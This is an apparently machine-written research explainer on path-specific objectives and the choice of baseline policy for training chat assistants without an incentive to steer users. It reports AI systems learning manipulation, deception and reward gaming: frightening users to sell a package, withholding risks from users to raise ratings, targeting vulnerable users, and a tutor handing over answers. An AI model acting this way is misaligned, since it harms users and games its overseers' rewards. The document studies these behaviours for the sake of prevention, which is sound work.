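# Choosing the baseline for user replies when a chat assistant is trained not to steer its users

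## How an assistant's score comes to depend on steering the user

A chat assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to hold conversations. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes messages, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring messages more likely. The judge may be a user with a thumbs-up button, a paid rater, or a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

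An assistant's replies partly shape what the user writes next, the user's mood, and any rating the user gives at the end. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by helping the user better or by making the user easier to please. One proposed remedy is the *path-specific objective*, a training objective that counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. For a chat assistant, those are the paths that do not run through the user's state of mind. The developer calculates the score as if that state had developed under some other way of answering, called the *baseline policy*, so the assistant gains nothing by steering the user.

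The baseline might be an assistant that stays silent, an older model or a human adviser, and each implies a different imagined user. Researchers have tested path-specific objectives in small games and simulated recommender systems. There seems to be no published test in multi-turn chat, so claims about chat rest on theory and inference from those simpler settings.

### The causal graph of a chat

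A causal graph joins variables with arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. The graph of a short chat needs five variables. The assistant's first message affects the *user state*, which is the beliefs, preferences and mood behind what the user writes. Nobody observes this state directly. The user state and the first message together produce the *reply*, the text the user sends. The assistant reads the reply and writes its next message. The score depends on both messages and the user state, since a frightened person and a calm one may rate the same advice differently.

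*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this dependence of the score on the user. It replaces the single reward function with a family of them, and a parameter representing the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions determines which one applies. The AI's actions can change that parameter. The paper compares eight natural notions of alignment for this setting and concludes that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. This is a reason to have modest expectations of any single objective, including path-specific ones.

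How much of this graph is present in training depends on how the developer scores conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses both single-turn and multi-turn training. In single-turn training, the model writes one response to a conversation from a dataset, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends, so nothing the user would have done next can affect the score. In multi-turn training, the model continues its own conversations with a simulated user. The reward model scores each message in light of the conversation so far, and the reward is the mean of those scores, so an early message can increase the reward by changing what the user says later.

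*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with rewards for whole conversations and a frozen *user simulator*, a model (usually a language model) that produces the replies a user might give. The simulated user's words do not enter the loss function, so the algorithm never trains the assistant to write them. But the assistant's score can still depend on steering the user, because any reward those words help produce counts towards the assistant's own messages.

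### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the kind of incentive at issue. They call it an instrumental control incentive, *control incentive* for short: an agent has one over a variable if it could score better by changing that variable. To make this exact, let $U$ be the total score, $X$ the variable, and $X_d$ the value that $X$ would take if the agent's action were $d$. There is a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the agent observes,

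$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

In words, the agent's action stays as it is, but $X$ behaves as though the action had been $d$. If the expected score changes, part of the score depended on the agent's influence over $X$. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a more intuitive version, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other through everything else. If the first copy affects the score, there is a control incentive over $X$.

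The graph alone is also enough to tell whether a control incentive over a variable is possible. It is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the action, through the variable, to the score. In a chat, one such path runs from message to user state to score. Another runs from message to reply to next message to score, so a developer has to decide whether to hold the user's words or the user's state at a baseline value. Everitt and colleagues prove that no model with a given graph has the incentive if the graph lacks such a path, but if the path exists, they prove only that some model with that graph has the incentive. The graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

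Whether the analysis finds an incentive to steer the user also depends on how one draws the graph. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers an agent that picks actions to maximise reward in a two-step problem, and so may have a control incentive over the state in between. If the same agent is drawn as a function that picks the action with the highest *estimated* future reward, the path through the later state disappears from the graph, though the agent behaves exactly as before. By the same reasoning, single-turn training protects less than it appears to if the reward model has learned to predict how satisfied a user will be an hour later.

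In an invented example of this incentive, a user asks an assistant about home security. A plain first message scores 0.50 and leaves a 0.1 chance that the user is worried. An alarming one scores 0.45 and leaves a 0.8 chance. The assistant then chooses its second message without knowing whether the user is worried. Basic advice scores 0.7 with a calm user and 0.4 with a worried one, while a paid security package scores 0.3 with a calm user and 0.9 with a worried one.

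Ordinary training adds the scores from the two turns. A plain opening followed by basic advice scores 0.50 + (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 1.17. An alarming opening followed by the package scores 0.45 + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.23, the highest of any combination, so training favours frightening the user and then selling to them. The definition keeps the alarming opening and the package but sets the user's worry to the level a plain opening would have produced, which lowers the score to 0.81. The difference of 0.42 is what the assistant gained by worrying the user.

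The assistant's incentive at turn 1 depends on what it will do at turn 2. If it were always going to give basic advice, a worried user would score it 0.3 lower than a calm one. Raising the chance of worry from 0.1 to 0.8 would then lower its score by 0.21 on average, so it would have a control incentive to keep the user calm. The definition of a control incentive covers both making the user worried and keeping the user calm. Carey illustrates how one decision's incentive depends on another with a two-digit combination lock. An agent that has entered the wrong first digit has no incentive to choose any particular second digit, because none will open the lock.

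The graphical test is for single decisions, but conversations have many turns. Everitt and colleagues suggest either holding every decision but one to a fixed policy or treating the whole policy as one decision. The second option loses some detail, because the analyst can no longer tell at which turn the incentive arises.

Language models do learn strategies of this kind when training rewards them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In their "action-advice" setting, a user who is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, asks the assistant for advice, acts, and continues to rate the conversation. Users who took the harmful option had a good experience, which could lead to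 higher ratings, so the assistant's advice could raise its score on the next turn by changing what the user did. During training the model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users took the harmful option far more often.

The experimenters concede that this set-up is unrealistic, but their results in a therapy-like setting make it harder to dismiss. Even when only 2% of users in that setting were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character and behaved appropriately with the rest.

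In the single-turn therapy conversations, the model gained reward mainly by recognising a weakness the user already had, whereas in action-advice it gained reward by changing what the user did. The remedy, a path-specific objective, removes the reward for changing the user's state. But as far as the causal graph shows, it leaves in place the reward for exploiting the state the user arrived in.

### The path-specific objective

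The tool for separating these gains comes from statistics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl describes a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A manufacturer who hopes to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin. Pearl compares treatment with no treatment while holding each patient's aspirin at the level that patient would have taken untreated. The difference is the drug's "natural direct effect".

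A *path-specific effect* generalises this to any set of arrows. To calculate it, we choose the arrows whose influence should count and recompute every variable in the graph. Each variable receives, along the chosen arrows, the values that follow from the real action and, along all other arrows, the values that would have followed from a reference action. The effect is the resulting outcome minus the outcome of taking the reference action. In the home-security chat, with the package to follow, switching from a plain to an alarming opening raises the score by 0.37. This is the sum of 0.42 through the user's worry and −0.05 through the direct path.

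*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this measurement into a training objective. The objective is meant for what the paper calls *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. There may be no defensible way to rank the beliefs a user could hold, and even if there is, we may not trust the designers of an AI system to write the ranking down. The paper proposes that designers leave the delicate state out of the reward and remove the agent's reason to influence it.

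Their objective scores a candidate action $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would have followed from it, $\pi$ is the policy that the designer assumes for later steps, and $\epsilon$ stands for all the chance factors. This is the return from action $a$ when the delicate state takes the value it would have had under the default action. (The full definition subtracts the return of the default action itself, which does not change the ranking of the candidates.)

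The construction cuts the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world's state, at the present step and every later one. In a chat, the rest of the state presumably includes the transcript. From this point on, the imagined user must therefore be having a different conversation with the baseline policy, the *counterfactual conversation*, and cannot have read the real one.

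For the home-security chat, this means fixing the chance that the user is worried at a baseline value $p$ that does not depend on the first message. The table gives the total score of each pair of messages under ordinary training and under two possible baselines, which set $p$ to the chance of worry after a plain opening and after an alarming one.

| First message, then second | Ordinary training | Worry fixed at p = 0.1 | Worry fixed at p = 0.8 |
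|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, then basic advice | 1.17 | **1.17** | 0.96 |
| Plain, then package | 0.86 | 0.86 | **1.28** |
| Alarming, then basic advice | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Alarming, then package | **1.23** | 0.81 | 1.23 |

With worry fixed, the plain opening scores 0.05 more than the alarming one at any value of $p$, because the two openings then differ only in their own scores. The incentive therefore goes away whichever baseline is chosen, but the baseline does determine the second message. Basic advice scores 0.7 − 0.3$p$ and the package scores 0.3 + 0.6$p$, which are equal at $p$ ≈ 0.44. The assistant is trained to give basic advice if the baseline has less worry than that, and to sell the package if it has more.

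The right-hand column shows the effect of a badly chosen baseline. The assistant learns to open plainly and then offer the security package, for a training score of 1.28. It no longer frightens users, but it offers them the package even though nine in ten real users are calm after a plain opening. The real score of this pair is therefore 0.86, the lowest of the four.

The margin is constant at 0.05 because the numbers in this example make the value of the first message independent of the user's worry. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin, so the drug has no effect if aspirin is held at zero but works if it is held at a higher dose. A chat could behave the same way if, say, worried users rated an alarming opening highly and calm users disliked it. Any fixed baseline would still remove the control incentive,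 but the baseline would then influence the choice of first message as well as the second.

### Two conditions on the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues place two conditions on the value a designer fills in for the delicate state. It must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, because this would restore the path the objective was meant to remove. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that training algorithms converge would no longer apply.

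Because the estimate can't depend on the present action, a developer training a chat assistant can't use the user's next reply to judge how worried the user is, even though that would be the most convenient evidence. The assistant's message affects that reply. If the developer infers worry from the reply, an alarming opening raises $p$ to 0.8, a plain one lowers it to 0.1, and the scores return to those of ordinary training. The developer can safely use what the user wrote *before* the message, at least for that one message.

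Because the baseline must not depend on the current policy, a developer cannot use the latest version of the assistant as its own baseline. Suppose a developer did this in the home-security chat, starting from a model that tends to open with an alarming message. The baseline worry is 0.8, so training favours a plain opening followed by the package. Once the model opens plainly, the baseline worry drops to 0.1, and the best second message becomes basic advice. Training settles after this one change of direction, but only because a plain opening scores best at every $p$. In a longer conversation, where more depends on the baseline, training might not settle.

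This second problem concerns convergence and does not necessarily bring the incentive back. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, decoupled approval, as related to their method, and its baseline is the current policy. It avoids the control incentive by drawing a separate sample from that policy, so the filled-in value does not depend on the action the agent took.

A baseline can satisfy both conditions and still be hard to compute, because outside a simulator the relevant effects generally cannot be determined from experiments without further assumptions.

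### Stability, and influence without an incentive

An assistant without a control incentive can still change its users, because its messages still reach them. Its score just no longer depends on how those messages affect them. Carey describes the agent's task as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable, although in fact it can.

Suppose that, in the home-security example, the alarming opening scores 0.55 at turn 1 instead of 0.45, perhaps because raters find it more vivid. With worry fixed at any baseline value, the alarming opening now scores 0.05 higher than the plain one. The path-specific objective then trains the assistant to use the alarming opening, which leaves 80% of its users worried, even though the assistant has no control incentive over their worry.

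Whether this is acceptable depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. A state is stable if influence that nobody aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already live with influences pulling in many directions. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but evidence of stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". In their simulation, even a recommender that chose topics at random shifted users' preferences somewhat.

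Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem goes beyond occasional accidents. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. A newcomer who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may conclude that the sword made the difference and buy one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. A designer can remove the incentive to distort the player's ranking of the swords by rewarding the system for the purchases the player would have made with the original ranking. But the match also teaches the player other things about the game, and those still count towards the reward. If they are correlated with changes in the ranking, Armstrong and Gorman say, the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. The researchers who proposed the incentive framework agreed that an agent may still influence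 a variable it has no control incentive over. They replied that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals.

Removing the incentive can still do some good. A commenter on the same post gives the example of a recommender that lines up five posts for a user, who stops at the first link they don't follow. The user has a 50% chance of following a link to a cat post and a 40% chance of following the first panda link, but reading one panda post makes them follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts slightly less than 1, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the score is calculated as though the user's tastes had not changed, the panda posts earn only about 0.66 clicks, and the recommender shows cats. The commenter adds that this has limits, because if every available post changes people's opinions, then opinions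 will change whatever the system chooses.

In chat, the direct score can itself reward replies that disempower the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models, the kind of reward model that developers use to train assistants, on 360 synthetic prompts where a reply could do this. For example, a reply might give a verdict on a value judgement that the user ought to make, instead of asking about the user's own values. A standard preference model sometimes scored disempowering replies higher than available alternatives, though its preference was weaker than raw user feedback would suggest. This kind of score applies to the message itself. If an assistant learns to give verdicts because they score well on their own, holding the user state at a baseline value will not stop it, and users may well come to rely on the verdicts.

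Carey uses a separate term, *impact incentive*, for cases where every optimal policy moves a variable away from its value under some baseline, whether or not the movement helps the agent. The graphical test is much easier to pass than the one for control incentives, because the variable and the score only have to lie downstream of the agent's decision, as they always do in a chat. The obvious response is to add an impact measure, which penalizes the distance between the user's actual state and the baseline state. This penalty makes the score depend on the user's state again, so the assistant has a control incentive to hold the user close to the baseline. The penalty would apply even if the user changed their mind because they learned something true.

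Carey would use a path-specific objective where the worry is deliberate manipulation, and an impact measure where the designer has a clear specification of how the variable should behave. Designers usually lack such a specification for the beliefs and moods of people who talk to an assistant, which is much of the reason for treating those beliefs and moods as delicate.

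## What is set to its baseline value: the user's words or the state of mind behind them

To apply a path-specific objective to a chat, a developer has to decide whether to set the whole text of the user's reply to its baseline value, or the state of mind behind the reply, or only one part of that state, such as a belief, a preference or the user's trust in the assistant. The user's next message contains much of the information the assistant needs to help, so replacing too much of it can remove the reward for helping along with the reward for steering.

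Let $m$ be the message the assistant sends and $\bar m$ the message the baseline policy would have sent. Let $Z_m$ and $Z_{\bar m}$ be the user states that follow from each, and let $f$ stand for the way a user turns a message and a state into a reply. In ordinary training, the assistant receives the reply $f(m, Z_m)$. The three alternatives are:

- $f(\bar m, Z_{\bar m})$, if the developer replaces the reply text;
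- $f(m, Z_{\bar m})$, if the developer replaces only the user state;
- $f(m, D_{\bar m}, K_m)$, if the developer splits the state into a delicate component $D$ and a remainder $K$, and replaces only $D$.

Farquhar and colleagues' objective seems to fit the second and third options better than the first, because it keeps the arrows that run from the assistant's message and from the delicate state to everything else, which in a chat would include the user's reply.

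### A clarifying question

Suppose a user asks for a pharmacy that is open late, and the assistant knows only that the user lives in one of two equally likely cities. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the score because it takes up the user's time. An assistant that guesses scores 0.5 on average, while one that first asks which city the user lives in scores 0.9.

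Now suppose the developer replaces the text of the user's reply with its baseline value. The baseline policy would have guessed a pharmacy, and the user would have replied "thanks". The assistant asks for the city, reads "thanks", and still has to guess. Asking now scores 0.4, so training discourages it. Experiments that replay recorded user messages fix the text in the same way.

A baseline policy that asks for the city doesn't solve the problem, because the imagined user then names the city whatever the assistant's first message was. An assistant that opens with a pleasantry is still told the city and scores 1.0 in training. Real users would not volunteer the city, so the assistant would again have to guess. When the reply text is fixed, no message can earn credit for the reply it brings about.

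If the developer replaces only the user's state of mind, the imagined user reads the real question and answers it in the state of mind the baseline conversation would have produced. That user still lives in the same city, so asking the question scores 0.9 again.

A method for choosing when to ask questions relies on the same combination of a fixed state and a responsive reply. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that estimates what a question is worth before asking it. The assistant samples a possible intent from its beliefs about what the user wants and simulates the answer that a user with this intent would give. It then updates its beliefs and calculates how well it could act on them. The value of the question $m^{\text{ask}}$ is

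$$\text{VoI}(s, b, m^{\text{ask}}) = \mathbb{E}_{m^{\text{ans}}}\left[V^{\text{act}}(s', b')\right],$$

where $s$ and $b$ are the present situation and beliefs, $s'$ and $b'$ are the same things after the answer $m^{\text{ans}}$, and $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting. In a household planning task, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

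Although the method involves no training and isn't a path-specific objective, it keeps the simulated user's intent fixed while letting the answer depend on the question, so a question can be valuable without changing what the user wants. If the answers came from a conversation in which the question was never asked, asking it would have drawbacks but no benefit.

Methods that train models to ask questions also depend on the reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) uses preferences over two turns, so a question gets credit for the answer it makes possible. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the reward depends on whether a simulated user reaches the right answer. The assistant can also skip the question and give a longer response that covers several interpretations. If the reply text were fixed,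 training would presumably favour these longer responses, since they don't need a reply.

Replacing only the user's state is complicated in longer conversations because the user's memory of the chat is arguably part of that state. If the assistant lists three hotels at turn 1 and asks at turn 3 whether the second one suits, a user whose whole state comes from the baseline conversation wouldn't know about that hotel. The developer can let the imagined user reread the real transcript, as real users can, but must then assume that rereading it doesn't change the user's state of mind.

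### Information that flows from the assistant to the user

If the user's beliefs are held at their baseline value, a clarifying question is still useful, because the user already knows the answer. But most help involves telling the user something new, and in that case the assistant gets no credit for what the user does with the new information.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two one-step games that illustrate the difference. Each game has a signaller, the agent in training, and a target, which sees the signaller's move before making its own. The experimenters fixed the target's strategy in advance.

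In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target attacks if and only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point for an honest retreat and 2 points for pretending to be strong, so ordinary training teaches it to defend every time.

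The path-specific objective removes the causal arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision. The signaller's move then affects its reward only through the point for the suitable move, so a weak signaller learns to retreat, which is the best honest policy.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. It reports a number to the target, which then bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The target does best to believe every report, since most are true. Ordinary training teaches the signaller to lie in that one case in ten.

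Here the signaller's report can affect its reward only through the target's bet. If that influence is removed, every report earns the same reward, so the signaller learns nothing and the target can only guess. Holding the target's belief about the number at a baseline value would have the same effect, because the report can influence the bet only through that belief.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, in which a monitor blocks unsafe policies and substitutes a safe one. Their version starts from a reference policy known to be honest. Whenever training proposes a better policy, the shield checks every possible setting of the game and accepts the policy only if it never deceives the target. A policy counts as deceptive if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the signaller does not share. Shielding found the best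 honest policy in both games.

It is much harder to see how shielding would work in chat. The check covered every possible setting of a tiny game and had to establish what both players believed. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows how reliably it finds good policies from there. A shield against deception would also miss manipulation that uses only true statements, such as the alarming opening in the home-security example if it quoted accurate burglary figures.

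Helpful chat resembles the second game wherever the benefit depends on what the user does next. For example, directions to a station are useful only if the user follows them. How closely chat resembles that game depends on how the developer scores the assistant. If a reward model rates each message on its own, the assistant has a direct source of reward, like the point for a suitable move in the first game, and can still learn to write good messages. If the score measures only whether the user succeeded, nearly all of the reward depends on what the user does. Sahbane and colleagues note that removing the influence that makes deception possible also stops an agent from persuading, teaching or coordinating with a person.

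### Conversations that are supposed to change a belief

A tutor's purpose is to change what a student knows. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor a simulated student in maths over conversations of up to 16 turns. The reward was based on how often the student could solve the problem after the conversation, minus a penalty if any of several AI judges found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

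| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained on solve rate alone | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained on solve rate, with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained without the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

A path-specific objective that held the student's knowledge at its baseline value would make the solve rate the same whatever the tutor did. The judges' verdict would then be the only reward for good tutoring, as in the last row, where the student gained less than it did with the untrained model. This is an inference, because nobody in the study trained a tutor with such an objective. The students were also language models, and the method has not been validated with human students.

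The second row shows why a developer might still want to restrict the path through the student's knowledge. A tutor rewarded only for correct answers mostly gives the student the answers. But giving an answer and explaining the problem well both raise the score by changing what the student believes about the problem, so holding that belief at its baseline value removes the credit for both.

The difference between a user's words and the state of mind behind them may matter once the user works without the assistant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve Connect Four or Othello puzzles with an AI assistant and then solve similar puzzles alone. People tended to do better alone if the assistant had explained the position (a correlation of 0.23) and worse if it had supplied the next move (−0.24). The participants'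 own requests partly determined which kind of help they got, so these correlations do not establish that explanations caused the better play.

The same problem arises when the assistant corrects a medical misconception. Suppose a user with a cold plans to take leftover antibiotics, and the assistant explains that antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. If the developer replaces the user's reply with its baseline, the next message might be "how many should I take?", which ignores the explanation. If the developer instead replaces the user's state of mind, the imagined user reads the correction but still believes that antibiotics will help. The assistant then learns to write its second message for someone who still needs convincing, and may lecture real users who accepted the point the first time.

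The assistant can still earn reward for the correction if a judge scores its accuracy. But the judge might give the same score to a correction in plain words and one in medical jargon, even though only the plain one would change what the user does. The user's change of mind would distinguish the two, and the objective discards that evidence.

A user whose mind has changed may write "you convinced me". If the reply text is replaced, this sentence disappears unless the baseline policy would have prompted it too. If the state of mind is replaced, a user who would have remained unconvinced under the baseline policy has no reason to write it. Either way, the assistant gains no reward by convincing the user. This is useful because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies have found that training models on whether the user was convinced makes them more persuasive.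 But the objective withholds the reward whether the user saw sound evidence or gave in to pressure.

### Replacing only the delicate components

A defender of path-specific objectives can reply that the developer does not have to replace the user's whole state of mind in any of these cases. The student's knowledge of algebra and the patient's belief about antibiotics could change with the real conversation, while fear, political opinions and trust in the assistant stay at their baseline values.

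Farquhar and colleagues similarly treated users' preferences as delicate in their simulated recommender, but not users' loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by being good. Their objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably affecting loyalty. This shows that the method can hold one part of a user's state at its baseline and leave another free to change. However, the simulation stored preferences and loyalty as separate sets of numbers, and a chat user's state is not divided this way.

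A developer could use a user simulator to split the user's state of mind into parts. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, trained one that describes the user's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style before writing the reply. The developer could then, in principle, take the emotion from the baseline conversation and the belief from the real one. But Wu and colleagues point out that the descriptions can overlap, and that people merge many influences into a single utterance. The simulator also has no separate description of trust in the assistant. It beat the alternatives but still matched real users poorly, scoring only about 6 out of 100 for agreement with what people wrote to chat assistants.

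The components also affect one another. A patient may accept the correction about antibiotics because they trust the assistant, so holding trust at a low baseline value would make the imagined patient reject it. Trust affects even the reply to the clarifying question. If the baseline policy would have left the user suspicious, the imagined user may refuse to name their city, and the assistant learns not to ask. If that policy would have left the user very trusting, the assistant may learn to ask intrusive questions that real users would resent.

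Sahbane's second game is harder because the signaller can help or harm the target through the same belief. Suppose the developer holds the target's trust at a baseline value and lets the target's belief about the number respond to the report. The signaller can then earn reward for true reports, so it learns something. Fixing trust also removes its incentive to build trust, but it can still earn the extra reward for lying one time in ten, since the trusting target believes whatever it reports.

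Dividing the user's state of mind by subject can't settle this, because informing and manipulating differ in how they change a belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that the person can examine, and manipulation as getting around or undermining the person's capacity to reason. On these definitions, a developer should keep some paths into a belief and cut others. A path-specific objective could do this in principle, but the causal graph would need separate variables for, say, the evidence in a message and the pressure in it, and someone would have to measure how much each contributed to the change in belief.

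Experiments with people suggest that this would be difficult. Akbulut and colleagues ran studies with 10,101 participants, many of whom discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with a model that had a covert goal. Some versions of the model were told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others were given only the goal and told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of messages from the versions told to manipulate and 8.8% of messages from the others. Both changed beliefs more than static information cards did, but the difference between them was not significant. The results varied by subject, and in the investment conversations the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing views more often.

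Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether signs of manipulation in a text predict how far beliefs move. They measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked an AI for everyday advice, then scored the conversations with nine existing measures of manipulation, ethics or persuasiveness. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the change in belief. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A developer therefore can't assume that a large change in belief came from manipulation, or use these measures to work out how much of a change to cancel.

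Another option is to judge the change itself. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared language models' influence on people's opinions with the opinion shifts in four Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue before giving their views. The two were positively associated, which they take as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial. A developer could perhaps allow credit for changes in the direction that deliberation tends to produce. But these polls cover few subjects and measure net shifts across a group, so they are little help in judging whether one user had good reasons for changing their mind.

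Farquhar and colleagues also call the choice of what to treat as delicate a "complicated ethical decision", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict beneficial educational and emotional uses of AI. The decision may be easier for products with a narrow role. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system's role may lead its designer to put part of the world off limits, much as a judge may have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences. Similarly, the developer of a maths tutor could let the student's beliefs about algebra vary and hold everything else at its baseline value. A general assistant has no such fixed role, and a single conversation may go from algebra to antibiotics to an election, so its developer would need a rule for deciding which of the user's beliefs to hold at baseline at each turn.

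## A silent assistant as the baseline

Once a developer has decided which part of the user's state to replace, they need a baseline policy to supply the replacement. A silent assistant is an obvious candidate, because it seems natural to compare the assistant's users with users whom nobody steered. Silence also appears to spare the developer from deciding what a good answer would have been. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar earlier proposal, in which an agent's reward depends on what would have happened if the agent had taken no actions.

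In a chat, though, silence could mean at least four different things:

- The assistant sends an empty message, and the user sees a blank reply.
- The assistant sends a message with no content, such as "Acknowledged."
- The user never opens the chat and spends the time some other way.
- The assistant talks without any aim, like a recommender that picks items at random.

These kinds of silence would probably leave users in different states. Someone who asks a question and sees a blank reply may think the app is broken, while "Acknowledged." may seem dismissive. A person who never opened the chat has no reason to be annoyed, but may have asked a friend the same question. Some experiments come close to the last three kinds of silence, but none seems to involve an assistant that simply fails to answer.

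### When the imagined user stops replying

In the home-security example, suppose a user who gets no answer has a 0.2 chance of being worried. With worry fixed at that level, basic advice scores 0.64 as the second message, and the security package scores 0.42. The best pair is a plain opening followed by basic advice, for a total of 1.14. This pair also gives real users the best result without frightening them. The choice would change only if silence left more than about 44% of users worried, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact share.

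The silent baseline is harder to use for longer conversations. A real user who asks a question and gets no answer might write "hello?" and then leave, after which the counterfactual conversation contains no more user replies.

If the developer replaces the text of the user's replies, the assistant will see blank replies from the second or third turn onwards, and training would presumably push it to put everything into its first message. If the developer replaces only the user's state of mind, it is hard to say what that state is at turn 5 of a conversation the user left at turn 2. The user may have called a locksmith or gone to bed. To get a reply, the developer has to imagine bringing the user back and showing them a transcript of a conversation they took no part in.

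Silence can also do harm. Suppose the home-security user writes that someone broke in last night, and that 80% of such users stay worried if nobody answers, compared with 30% after a plain answer. The silent baseline then sets the chance of worry at 0.8. As in the earlier example with that figure, the assistant learns to open with a plain reply and then sell the package, although with real users basic advice would score 0.61 on average and the package only 0.48.

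Much more is at stake when a user writes that they are thinking about suicide. Getting no answer could make their distress worse. An assistant trained against this baseline would write its later messages for a user who had received no answer, and it would get no reward for easing the real user's distress. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default action from a trustworthy policy, and ignoring people in crisis is not a trustworthy policy.

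### The inaction policy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes silence by assuming there is an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. A person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would still change under this policy, and the paper calls the distribution of possible changes the *natural reward evolution*. A system influences the person if this distribution is different when the system acts. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than that of a control incentive and closer to Carey's impact incentive.

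One of the paper's eight notions of alignment uses the natural reward evolution as a baseline. Its *natural-shifts* objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the person's state and $R_\theta$ is the score that a person in that state would give to action $a_t$, which takes the world from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. In words, the developer scores each action as the person would have scored it at that moment if the system had never done anything. Since people change by themselves, the developer averages over the states they might have reached. This avoids some of the "lock-in" that comes from always using a person's starting preferences. The paper lists Farquhar and colleagues' work among those that implicitly use a similar objective.

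The paper illustrates the problem with Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this exposure at −100 at first, and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then over three or more steps it gets the highest total by converting him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. The natural-shifts objective instead uses the ratings of an imagined Bob who never sees the material, so each exposure scores −100 and the system leaves him alone.

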